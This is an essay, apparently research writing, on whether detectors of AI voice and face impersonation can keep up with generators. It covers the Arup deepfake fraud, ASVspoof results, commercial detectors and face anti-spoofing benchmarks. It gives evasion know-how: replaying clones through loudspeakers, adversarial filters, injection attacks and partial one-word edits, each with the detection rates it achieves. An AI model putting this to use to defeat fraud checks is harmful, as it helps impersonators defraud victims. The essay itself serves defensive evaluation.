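# Can detection of AI-generated impersonation keep pace with the generators?

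## Impersonation, detectors and what winning would mean

AI-generated impersonation is the use of software, called a generator, to imitate a particular person's voice, face or writing. When the output is audio, an image or video, people usually call it a deepfake. A detector is a program that scores how likely a recording, picture or piece of text is to be fake. Researchers have run public contests for detectors of synthetic speech since 2015. Deep neural networks now generate most fakes, but the contests did not include their output until 2019. It is an open question whether detectors can keep adapting to changes that large for many years.

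In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm with some 18,000 staff, got an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and later made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. The company was looking into it within a week of the first contact.

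Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told AFP that the fraudsters had found public video and audio of their targets on YouTube (*Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In a written reply to legislators in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said police believe the conference was a recording (*Combating frauds involving deepfake*, Hong Kong government). The fraudster gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. If so, the fraudsters never had to generate video live or answer questions during the call.

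Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). The attackers had compromised none of the firm's systems. Greig tried to make a live fake of himself with open-source software to see how hard it would be. It took about 45 minutes and, by his own account, was not very convincing.

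### What gets imitated, and where a check can sit

Voices are probably the easiest to copy from a small sample. A text-to-speech system reads typed words aloud in the victim's voice, and a voice conversion system turns one person's recording into another person's voice. The newest of these systems need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a report on the latest of the speech contests. Impersonators commonly fake a face by swapping the victim's onto a real person on camera, though generators can also produce a whole video. Imitating someone's writing takes samples of their emails or posts and a language model that can continue in the same style. In the Arup case, police tied deepfake technology only to the video conference, and a person may well have written the email.

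A check for impersonation can run at a biometric login, on a live call, on a posted file or on a message. Hong Kong police have dealt with cases of all four. From September 2022 to July 2023, a syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, where the fake has to pass an automated identity check. Arup was targeted through a fake call, as was a second company, whose employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake boss in May 2024. Police also counted 21 posted clips impersonating officials or celebrities between November 2023 and the end of May 2024. The message case is again Arup, where instant messages followed the call.

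A detector has something different to work with in each of these places. At a login, the organisation controls the app, already holds a genuine sample of the customer, and can ask for another try. It also runs a matching system, but matching is separate from detection because a good clone is made to match. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the contest's data, describes a speaker verification system that told genuine speakers apart with an error rate of about 5% but did far worse against cloned voices.

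A call leaves little time for analysis, and compression has already degraded the sound and picture, but the person on the other end can test the caller. Hong Kong police suggest asking the caller to turn their head, which would expose a recording because it could not respond. Analysts can spend hours on a posted file, but they may not know how many times it has been cropped and recompressed. A text message may be only forty words long, with no sound or image to examine.

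### How a fake reaches its target

Two identical fakes can need different defences if they reach the system by different routes. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays something false to the sensor, such as a printed photo, a mask, a phone screen held up to the camera or a loudspeaker next to the microphone. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such attacks, covers only attacks at the capture device.

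In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor, for example by replacing the camera feed with a video file. iProov (2025), a company that sells face verification, also distinguishes these attacks from those shown to a camera. A screen held up to a lens leaves glare, a pixel pattern and a suspicious flatness that a detector can look for. Injected video has none of these, but the attacker has to tamper with a device or its software, which can leave other evidence. Standards bodies have begun to treat injection as a separate problem. *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, from the US federal standards institute NIST, adds provisions on deepfakes and injection. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, has since added criteria for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST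 revision*.

Speech researchers use the terms more loosely, often treating "spoofing" and "presentation attack" as synonyms. But one of the two scenarios in the ASVspoof 5 contest is an injection, in which synthetic speech enters a telephone line without passing through the air.

When a fake file or call is meant for a person, the attacker only has to convince that person, as at Arup, rather than beat a biometric system. A detector can still help, but it would have to run in the conferencing software, on the employee's laptop or on the platform that hosts the file, and someone would have to notice its warning and act on it.

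### From a score to a decision

Nearly all detectors are classifiers that learn from examples. Developers collect and label genuine recordings and fakes, and the program turns each one into numbers. For speech, these numbers might describe how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, or they might come from a large speech model that another team trained for general use. Training adjusts the classifier until the two groups get different scores. The classifier then gives each new input a single score.

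To turn a detector's scores into decisions, an operator has to pick a threshold and flag every clip that scores at or above it. The table gives invented scores for ten voice clips, with higher scores for more suspicious clips.

| Clip | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Genuine | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| Genuine | 0.20 | pass | pass | pass |
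| Fake | 0.30 | flag | pass (miss) | pass (miss) |
| Genuine | 0.35 | flag (false alarm) | pass | pass |
| Fake | 0.55 | flag | flag | pass (miss) |
| Genuine | 0.60 | flag (false alarm) | flag (false alarm) | pass |
| Fake | 0.70 | flag | flag | flag |
| Fake | 0.85 | flag | flag | flag |
| Fake | 0.95 | flag | flag | flag |
| **False alarm rate** | | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| **Miss rate** | | 0% | 20% | 40% |

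The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of fakes that it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. At a threshold of 0.50, both rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and a detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. With five of each, there are 25 pairs. The fake at 0.30 outscores three genuine clips, the one at 0.55 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five, which makes 22 pairs out of 25 and an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Even with an AUROC of 0.88, no threshold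 in the table brings both errors below 20%.

Biometric standards call the miss rate APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and the false alarm rate BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), where "bona fide" means genuine. The speech papers swap the everyday terms. Wang and colleagues use "miss" for a genuine speaker who is rejected and "false alarm" for a fake that is accepted.

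EER slightly overstates a detector's performance because it uses the threshold that best suits the test data, which nobody can find without knowing which clips are fake. In real use, the operator has to choose a threshold in advance. In the ASVspoof 5 results, one team's system separated genuine from fake speech better than any rival in its track, but it gave every clip the same verdict at the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, while the threshold assumed a different scale. Wang and colleagues fixed most of the problem with a one-line conversion of the scores. So a bad result in real use can come from a bad threshold, which is easier to fix than a detector that cannot tell genuine speech from fake.

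### Testing on attacks the detector has not met

Suppose the five fakes came from one generator, and a new generator appears whose fakes all score 0.25 lower. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.50, the miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, because only two of the five fakes still reach the threshold. The false alarm rate stays the same because the genuine clips' scores haven't changed, so an operator who watches only customer complaints will see no change.

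This is why benchmarks hold back some attack methods for the final test. A detector trained on a tool's output may have learned that tool's particular traces, so testing it on more output from the same tool mostly measures how well it remembers them, and fraudsters may use other tools. Similarly, ISO/IEC says that so many physical fakes are possible that error rates measured on one set "cannot be assumed to be applicable to a different set". For fingerprints alone, current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds of fake.

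Average detection rates also hide the problem. The standard describes two hypothetical systems facing ten kinds of attack. One detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while the other detects 85% of each kind. The first system is less secure, because an attacker who finds the tenth kind can succeed every time, unless something else prevents them from using it.

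ASVspoof 5, for example, holds back sixteen of its 32 attack methods for the final test. Eight of the others are in the training data and eight are in the development data that teams use for tuning, with different speakers in each part. A method absent from the training data counts as an unseen attack, but at least seven of the sixteen test methods are not entirely new, because they build on a method from the development data, for instance by adding a filter designed to fool detectors. Everything in the collection, genuine or fake, starts from people reading English audiobooks aloud.

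A cross-dataset test is harder because the detector is trained on one collection and tested on another, which different people made with different tools. The fakes differ, and so do the microphones, rooms, compression and sometimes the language of the genuine recordings, so a detector that relied on some accidental feature of its training collection does worse. Four of the leading ASVspoof 5 systems had EERs of about 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 data and, with one exception, above 10% on every other collection, including one made in 2015. These systems did worse on old fakes in unfamiliar recordings than on new fakes in familiar ones, which suggests that new generators are only part of the reason detectors fail.

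### Three meanings of winning

People often mean different things when they say that detection will or won't keep pace. The most demanding meaning is durable detection, in which a detector trained once and never updated still catches fakes years later from generators that did not exist when it was built, at error rates its users can accept. Held-back attacks and cross-dataset tests provide the closest evidence on this, but they are a rough substitute because every test collection contains only fakes that people could already make when it was assembled.

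Maintained detection is a weaker standard. As generators change, the detector gets worse, and its developers collect samples of the new fakes, retrain it and release an update, much as antivirus companies have done for decades. Defenders win in this sense if errors stay tolerable between updates and somebody keeps funding the work. That depends on how fast detectors get worse, how fast developers can update them, and whether developers can get samples. A fraudster who uses a private generator on a handful of victims leaves very little to train on.

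Deterrence would make impersonation unprofitable, however well detectors perform. The Arup employee exposed the fraud by checking with head office after the transfers, and the same check before the first transfer would have stopped it. Hong Kong police similarly advise people to phone and confirm when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. Such a rule works equally well against flawless and crude fakes, provided that the phone number doesn't come from the suspicious message and that busy people follow the rule.

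Deterrence can fail even when detectors do well, because attackers can repeat a cheap attack so often that they make a lot of money even if almost every attempt fails. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and of stealing about $129 million (CBS News, *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*). According to the indictment, they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half.

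## Detecting synthetic voices: the record since 2015

Since 2015, speech researchers have been testing voice detectors on fakes held back from training, so there is more than a decade of evidence on how the detectors cope with unfamiliar attacks. Voice logins need such detectors. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. A speaker verification system that they had set to accept only one impostor in 10,000 accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the tool.

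### How a voice detector works

The oldest approach starts with measurements that engineers choose by hand. A program cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy in each frequency band, and reduces the result to a few dozen numbers per slice, such as linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs). A fairly simple statistical model then checks whether these numbers look more like those of known genuine speech or known fakes. The model can't detect a fake if the generator leaves traces only in aspects of the sound that the numbers don't describe.

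An end-to-end network learns its own measurements from the raw sound wave. RawNet2 passes four seconds of audio (64,000 samples) through 20 frequency filters and then a stack of layers that summarise the whole clip. AASIST, a common baseline in recent studies, begins in much the same way and produces a map of the clip by time and frequency. It then treats frequency bands and stretches of time as nodes in a graph and learns how much weight to give each connection, which helps it detect an oddity in one band that recurs at certain moments. It has about 300,000 adjustable parameters, very few by current standards.

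Most of the best current detectors start from a large pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual relative XLS-R, or WavLM. These models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts from the rest. This allows training on enormous amounts of ordinary speech, 436,000 hours for XLS-R. Detector developers then add a small classifier and continue training on clips labelled genuine or fake.

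Hong and colleagues compared all three approaches on clones from the same tools that had supplied the training data. The equal error rate was 12.43% for an LFCC detector, 2.14% for RawNet2, 1.37% for AASIST, and 0.83% for XLS-R combined with AASIST. Adding the pre-trained XLS-R model to AASIST helped only a little on these familiar attacks.

Wav2vec 2.0 improves detection much more on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) trained AASIST and a wav2vec 2.0 detector on the same data from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. They tested both on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, gathered from social networks and video sites. AASIST had an equal error rate of 43%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and the wav2vec 2.0 detector had 11%.

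The likely reason is that detection data sets contain so little genuine speech. The 2019 training set has only 2,580 genuine clips, all from studio recordings. A small network trained from scratch can lower its training error by using any difference between those clips and the fakes, including incidental features of the studio recordings. A model pre-trained on a wide range of real speech already represents how much voices, rooms and microphones vary, so a detector built on it is less likely to treat an unfamiliar microphone as a sign of fakery. Pre-training can't make up for very narrow detection data, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same two detectors on a collection with only two speakers, the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER on In-the-Wild was 49%, worse than AASIST's 29%.

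### The contests from 2015 to 2021

The ASVspoof contests, short for automatic speaker verification spoofing, grew out of a conference session in 2013. The 2015 contest covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the 2017 contest covered replay, in which an attacker plays back a recording of the real person. In 2019 the organisers added neural generators such as WaveNet and Tacotron. Only six of the 19 generation methods in that year's main speech synthesis track appeared in the training data.

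The 2021 edition tested detection on speech that had been transmitted or compressed. One track sent recordings over telephone channels. Another applied the kind of lossy compression that social media platforms use, and its fakes came from more than 100 generation methods.

Detectors have since more or less mastered these editions. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that scores detectors on 14 test collections. The lowest equal error rates among open-source detectors were 0.12% on the 2019 contest, 0.82% on the 2021 telephone track and 1.49% on the 2021 compression track. But the contests drew almost all of their genuine speech from about 100 people reading aloud in a studio, so detectors had become very good at recognising fakes of those people in that setting.

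### ASVspoof 5

The next edition, held in 2024, took its genuine speech from almost 2,000 volunteers, who each recorded in their own room with their own equipment. The organisers also made the attacks harder to detect. In earlier editions they had only checked that the fakes could fool a speaker verification system. This time the people who made the test fakes could also submit them to stand-in detectors, see the scores and adjust their generators. This is closer to how a competent attacker would work, although the stand-ins weren't the contestants' own detectors.

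Seven of the sixteen held-back attacks also used adversarial filters, which slightly alter a finished fake to mislead a machine. One filter, Malafide, targets the detector, and another, Malacopula, targets the speaker verification system. The organisers also compressed many of the test recordings, both genuine and fake, with telephone codecs, MP3 or a neural network called Encodec.

Teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train only on the contest's own data, which ruled out pre-trained speech models. In the open condition, they could use outside data and pre-trained models, as long as none of the training data overlapped with the test speakers or recordings. Without this restriction, a speech model might have been trained on the recordings the organisers used to make the fakes.

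Wang and colleagues ran RawNet2 and AASIST as baselines. Both had done well in earlier contests, but their equal error rates (EERs) were now 36.04% and 29.12%. The best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open condition, which allowed pre-trained models. One team that used no pre-trained model scored 9.18% in both conditions, ranking second in the closed one and 26th in the open one. The lower error rates in the open condition came much more from large speech models than from system design.

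The closed results also show that detectors can catch advanced fakes and still miss crude ones. The hardest attack to detect in that condition was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech into sentences, and the easiest were two of the newest voice cloning systems. All eight attack methods in the training data were neural text-to-speech systems, so the detectors had probably learned to recognize the traces that neural networks leave when they produce a sound wave. MaryTTS leaves none of these traces because its snippets are real speech. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a freely available cloning system.

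To measure the harm from filters and compression, Wang and colleagues used a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates that is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for one that passes every clip as genuine. In the closed condition, Malafide raised the cost substantially when the organisers added it to a modern cloning system. Malacopula did less damage to detectors, as expected from its target, and the top entry did better on some of the filtered fakes than on the unfiltered originals. With pre-trained models, the gap between filtered and ordinary fakes shrank greatly, though filtered fakes were still harder to detect overall.

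Encodec, a neural codec, was the most damaging form of compression. The best closed entry had a cost of 0.35 on Encodec recordings and the next best had 0.55, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for the top two entries on the test as a whole. In the open condition the top three entries stayed below 0.2. A neural codec turns speech into a compact code and a second network regenerates the sound from it, which is close to what the last stage of a voice generator does. A genuine voice that has been through Encodec therefore carries traces much like those of a fake. Wang and colleagues concluded that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of fakery. If phone and messaging companies adopt neural codecs, a detector that depends on these traces would flag their customers' real voices as fake.

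### The same detectors on other recordings

After the contest, the organisers invited the top five open entrants to run their systems on older collections. All but the winner accepted. Each system scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each collection. The table shows the resulting EERs in percent, with the teams' contest codes.

| Test collection | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
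| ASVspoof 5 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 4.23 | 4.33 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.80 | 10.40 | 12.30 | 10.60 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27 | 17.33 | 16.73 | 26.63 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.73 | 18.70 | 13.13 | 25.57 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compression | 11.57 | 10.63 | 14.87 | 14.20 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.71 | 13.37 | 10.20 | 6.85 |

T43 did best on In-the-Wild and worst on the 2019 set, so a detector's result on one outside collection is a poor predictor of its result on another.

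The organisers then trained a single wav2vec 2.0 detector on different mixtures of the contests' training data and tested it on 14 collections. With ASVspoof 5 data alone, its average EER was 11.74%. Its EER was 2.50% on In-the-Wild but more than 20% on three other collections, one of them made by passing speech through neural codecs. Adding the 2015 and 2019 data, which were of the same general kind, left the average at 11.74%. No mixture gave acceptable results on every collection.

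Detectors trained on older data have the opposite problem. Dowerah and colleagues tested 12 open-source and three proprietary detectors on the 14 Arena collections. All but one of the open-source detectors had been trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives equal error rates (EERs), in percent, for three of the 15 detectors. Whispeak had the lowest average EER of all 15, and XLSR+SLS, which combines XLS-R with a small classifier, had the lowest among the open-source detectors.

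| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | CodecFake | Average over 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open-source) | 0.82 | 35.53 | 43.00 | 51.05 | 34.49 |
| XLSR+SLS (open-source) | 0.23 | 18.76 | 7.45 | 33.43 | 13.84 |
| Whispeak (proprietary) | 0.39 | 9.92 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 3.05 |

All three detectors do very well on ASVspoof 2019. On CodecFake, a collection of speech regenerated by neural codecs, AASIST does no better than chance and XLSR+SLS gets a third of the clips wrong, while Whispeak gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. But another proprietary detector, from Resemble AI, had an EER of 33.04% on CodecFake. Like all EERs, these figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy.

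Hong and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new generators. Their detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.83% on familiar tools to 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. The test had only 157 genuine and 169 fake clips, so that rate means about 39 genuine clips were wrongly flagged. Many of the clips came from demonstrations of systems that the public cannot run, so the recording conditions probably changed along with the generators. The same detector, trained only on Mandarin, had an EER of 3.48% on the English telephone track of ASVspoof 2021, so in this case a new language raised the error rate far less than new generators did.

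### Replaying the fake

One of the easiest ways to disguise a cloned voice is to play it through a loudspeaker and record it again. The second recording adds echo and noise and blurs the fine detail that detectors use. The ASVspoof 2019 replay track used only genuine speech, and its organisers simulated the playback in software. Zhang and colleagues built the EchoFake dataset to address these limitations. It has 81,890 clips from 13,005 speakers and 11 recent cloning systems, and the team replayed about half of the material through real devices in real rooms.

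Researchers trained three kinds of detector on each of three older collections. Tested on speakers, devices and cloning systems that were new to them, these detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 38% and 56%. The wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 43%, compared with 11% on In-the-Wild. Its pre-training on real speech did not protect it against audio played through a loudspeaker.

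Training on EchoFake itself helped, but the best detector's EER rose from 0.27% on familiar devices and cloning systems to 11.86% when both were new. At the threshold that gave the higher rate, it caught more than 99% of the direct clones and 97% of the replayed ones. Most of its errors involved real voices. It flagged 12% of the ordinary genuine clips and accepted about a third of the replayed genuine ones, which Zhang and colleagues count as false because a fraudster can replay the victim's own words. Those replayed clips contain no trace of a generator, so the detector has to rely on signs of the loudspeaker and the room, which differ from one set of devices to the next.

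### The commercial detectors of 2026

Error rates on the ASVspoof 5 test data have since fallen sharply. In the 2025 Arena results, Whispeak had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.92% on that data and Resemble AI had 16.29%. By November 2026, newer models from the two companies had EERs of 0.71% and 0.45% respectively, while Hiya had 0.79% and Modulate had 0.38%.

Neural Defend reports the lowest EER, 0.14%, from its own staff's test of its ARCAS 290M model on the complete test set (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*). The model made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings, missing 302 fakes and raising 219 false alarms. It caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including every attack that used an adversarial filter. Nearly half of the misses came from YourTTS, which was also the hardest system for the open entries in 2024. The Arena's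 maintainers don't state whether they use every recording, so the comparison with the other vendors is approximate, but the gap between 0.14% and the contest winner's 2.59% is so large that it is certainly real.

A company's results on a public test are open to doubt, but another leaderboard offers some check on them. Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology, scores detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half from about 25 current speech generators, and does not publish the labels. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that ARCAS made three errors on this test. Between May and October 2026, the leading system's error rate fell from 1.95% to 0.07%, and the number of systems with at least 95% accuracy rose from two to 13.

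Paid detectors can still be unreliable. In tests by Podonos, which scores each product at the threshold its vendor has chosen, Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender's flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine speech it accepted for analysis, and it declined 17.2% of the files. Of the 11 free detectors with downloadable weights, nine were only 48% to 63% accurate, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Several of these were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and two on ASVspoof 5. Open detectors also did badly on the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online that year.

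### Where the best detector fails

Selvarajan and colleagues ran ARCAS unchanged on nine other public benchmarks. It caught 99.6% of the 4.8 million fakes that were entirely generated and reached the detector directly. It did much worse on three other kinds of recording.

**Social media.** ML-ITW, a 2026 collection, contains genuine and fake speech of 180 public figures from seven platforms in 14 languages. Nobody knows which generators made the fakes. The platforms compressed every clip, and the clips often have music or noise on top. ARCAS had an EER of 11.05%, compared with 27.65% for the best detector tested in the ML-ITW paper. At its normal threshold, ARCAS missed 21% of the fakes and flagged 4% of the genuine clips. It caught 97% of the Spanish fakes but only 23% of the Russian ones, though there were just 44 Russian fakes.

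On the EchoFake dataset, the detector ARCAS caught 99.84% of voice clones when it received the audio directly, but 57.62% when the clones had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Its detection rate was lowest, at 38%, for replays recorded on wired earbuds. It accepted more than 99% of replayed genuine speech, which Selvarajan and colleagues label as genuine. Zhang and colleagues label the same clips as fake, so the equal error rate of 7.74% that Neural Defend reports for the harder half of EchoFake cannot be compared with the 11.86% in the original paper.

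**Partial fakes.** A forger can replace just a few words of a genuine recording. In the LlamaPartialSpoof dataset, a language model rewrites part of a sentence and a voice-cloning system generates the new words in the same voice. In the PartialEdit dataset, an editing tool changes one word. The table gives the share of fakes that ARCAS caught, by how much of the clip was synthetic.

| Collection | All synthetic | At least half | A quarter to a half | A tenth to a quarter | Less than a tenth |
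|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaPartialSpoof | nearly 100% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 4% |
| PartialEdit | (no such clips) | 93% | 63% | 25% | 2% |

In PartialEdit, ARCAS caught about a third of the one-word edits when the rest of the file was untouched, but all of the same edits when the whole file had passed through the editing tool's neural codec. The detector evidently responds to traces spread across the file rather than to the edit itself. That fits the replay results, since a loudspeaker and a microphone weaken such traces. It also fits ASVspoof 5, where the organisers found that neural codecs put similar traces into genuine speech.

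Lowering the threshold wouldn't catch many of these misses. Half of the fakes that ARCAS missed in ML-ITW scored 0.007 or less on a scale where 1 means certainly fake, and the missed one-word edits scored lower still. To catch them, the operator would have to flag a lot of genuine speech. An organisation that checks recorded statements or voice messages would need a tool or a person to examine each segment separately.

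### Why the scores improved so fast

Part of the improvement comes from better training data. The clearest evidence is Teffic-Audio, a detector whose developers describe their whole method and used only openly available data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Teffic-Audio* an EER of 1.45% with a single threshold across all 14 Arena collections. Their starting point, simply pooling 14 collections of fakes, gave an EER of 7.16%. Sampling each generator equally lowered it to 6.46%, and adding nearly two million more genuine clips lowered it to 5.44%.

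The biggest improvement came from distorting the training clips with echo, noise, filtering, dropped packets and many kinds of compression. This cut the detector's EER on ASVspoof 5 from 13.63% to 1.41%, and roughly halved AASIST's error on the Arena. So the network architecture was not the whole problem, and some apparent failures to recognise new generators were failures to cope with new channels.

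But Teffic-Audio's developers, working in 2026, could inspect the kinds of compression and attacks that entrants in 2024 had to prepare for without seeing. The developers' list of distortions includes Encodec, MP3, Opus, Speex and AAC, all of which the ASVspoof 5 organisers had applied to their test recordings. Their training data includes the official training portions of several Arena collections, among them ASVspoof 5 and CodecFake. They also report each comparison between designs on the same 14 test collections, and choices made that way tend to suit those collections. These are legitimate practices, and real phone calls use known codecs too, so a sensible developer would prepare for them. Teffic-Audio also has an EER of 1.32% on In-the-Wild, which is not in its training data.

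The commercial vendors have had the same advantage, because the ASVspoof 5 recordings have been public since 2024. Neural Defend did not fine-tune its model for particular benchmarks, but the original training data may have included them. The Podonos result makes pure memorisation unlikely, because the fakes there come from current generators and no vendor has the labels. It is weaker evidence on false alarms, because the genuine half of the test comes from three well-known public collections of read speech, which any vendor may have used for training, and because the vendors run their own models and submit the answers.

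ML-ITW may be the best guide to how detectors perform without that advantage. Its clips are recent, their generators are unknown, and ARCAS had an EER of 9.1% even on the English portion. The leading detectors now have EERs of around 1% on the older In-the-Wild collection, which was also drawn from the internet. The comparison is loose because the detectors are different, but I expect the EER on a newly collected set of real-world fakes to be much closer to 9% than to 1%.

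No published result covers an attacker who adapts to the detector in use, and Selvarajan and colleagues state that they did not assess one. ASVspoof 5 came closest, but its attackers tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors in 2024 and then stopped. ARCAS catches those filtered fakes two years later, which shows that those old filters don't work on this newer detector. The result doesn't cover an attacker who could submit clips to ARCAS and adjust a filter until the score dropped.

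Many attackers would need only to play a clone through a loudspeaker, which takes no knowledge of the detector and no technical skill. This cut the detection rate of the strongest published system from nearly 100% to 58%.

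## Detecting false faces at the camera

Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker weakens many of the traces that voice detectors rely on, but holding a false face up to a camera tends to add traces from the print, screen or mask. Researchers call the search for these traces presentation attack detection, or face anti-spoofing. The four datasets they test on most often date from 2012 to 2017, so the attacks in the main benchmark have stayed the same while detectors have changed completely.

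### What the camera records

A printed photograph held up to the camera shows the texture of the paper and colours distorted by the printer, and it may have visible edges, folds, or holes cut for the eyes and mouth. A phone or tablet screen reflects the room, and its pixel grid interferes with the grid of the camera's sensor, producing wavy bands called moiré patterns. Prints and screens are flat, so light falls on them differently than on a nose or a cheek. A mask has depth, and its wearer can turn their head, so a detector has to look for signs of the material or for edges around the eyes and mouth.

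Early detectors measured some of these cues directly. Local binary patterns, for example, compare each pixel with its neighbours and count how often each arrangement of lighter and darker pixels occurs. Skin and paper give different counts. Later networks learned to estimate depth from an ordinary picture. In training, they had to output a face-shaped depth map for a real person and a flat one for a print, which forced them to learn how light falls on a real face.

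Software can also look for a pulse in a steady video, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. A photograph doesn't show these changes. Some systems also test how the face reflects light, for instance by flashing colours on the phone's screen. Because of its shape, a real face reflects the colours less evenly than a sheet of paper does.

Most recent detectors start from a large pre-trained image model, much as the best voice detectors start from a speech model. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. FLIP, a detector from 2023, adapts CLIP by matching each face with phrases such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face". But some cues are hard to put into words. In *CPG-PAD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 recurring visual patterns from CLIP's internal representation of genuine and false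 faces, then trained a detector, also called CPG-PAD, to locate them in each picture. Some patterns were easy to recognise, such as fold lines and cut-out eye holes, and others were much subtler.

### Why results need a breakdown by attack type

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing standard for presentation attacks, a laboratory reports a separate miss rate for each type of attack, because a good average can hide one type that always gets through. The laboratory also measures the false alarm rate on genuine users.

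Test reports often give the false alarm rate at a fixed miss rate. BPCER100 is the false alarm rate when one attack in 100 gets through, and BPCER20 when one in 20 does. Research papers more often give the plain average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, under names such as half total error rate. In the rest of this section, "average error" means this average, which is 50% for guessing.

The SiW-Mv2 collection, a revision of the earlier SiW-M, shows how much depends on the type of attack. It contains 14 types. In its leave-one-type-out test, developers train a detector on 13 types and test it on the remaining one, then repeat this for each type. The table gives average errors, in percent, for the collection's 2022 baseline and three detectors from 2026: CPG-PAD, the detector in *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), and CP-JEPA, from *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation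 for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026).

| Held-back attack | 2022 baseline | DINOFAS | CP-JEPA | CPG-PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 9.60 | 9.88 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Screen replay | 17.90 | 5.93 | 9.22 | 2.62 |
| Silicone mask | 9.20 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Transparent mask | 0.00 | 3.25 | 2.87 | 0.57 |
| Make-up to look like someone else | 24.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
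| Make-up to hide one's identity | 1.30 | 7.47 | 12.49 | 0.77 |
| Cosmetic make-up | 10.90 | 6.32 | 3.45 | 4.19 |
| "Funny eye" covering | 29.50 | 19.62 | 11.57 | 4.45 |
| **Average of all 14 types** | 9.40 | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.02 |

CPG-PAD's average was 1.02%, but the detector was much weaker against two of the 14 types of false face. When the developers held back the novelty eye coverings, it had to flag 57% of genuine faces to keep its miss rate at 1%. The figure was 23% for cosmetic make-up and below 7% for each of the other 12 types, most of which were below 1%.

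Detectors handle impersonation better than these worst cases suggest, because eye coverings and ordinary make-up alter or hide the wearer's face without making it look like a particular victim's. Prints, screens, masks and impersonation make-up do copy a victim's face. Of these, screen replays were the hardest for CPG-PAD and CP-JEPA to detect. They are also among the cheapest attacks, since they need only a second phone and a video of the victim.

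The "unseen" fakes in this test still resemble the training data. When the silicone mask is held back, the detector is still trained on similar objects, including half masks, transparent masks and mannequin heads. The training and test recordings also come from the same collection, so they were made under similar conditions.

### Changing the phone, the room and the printer

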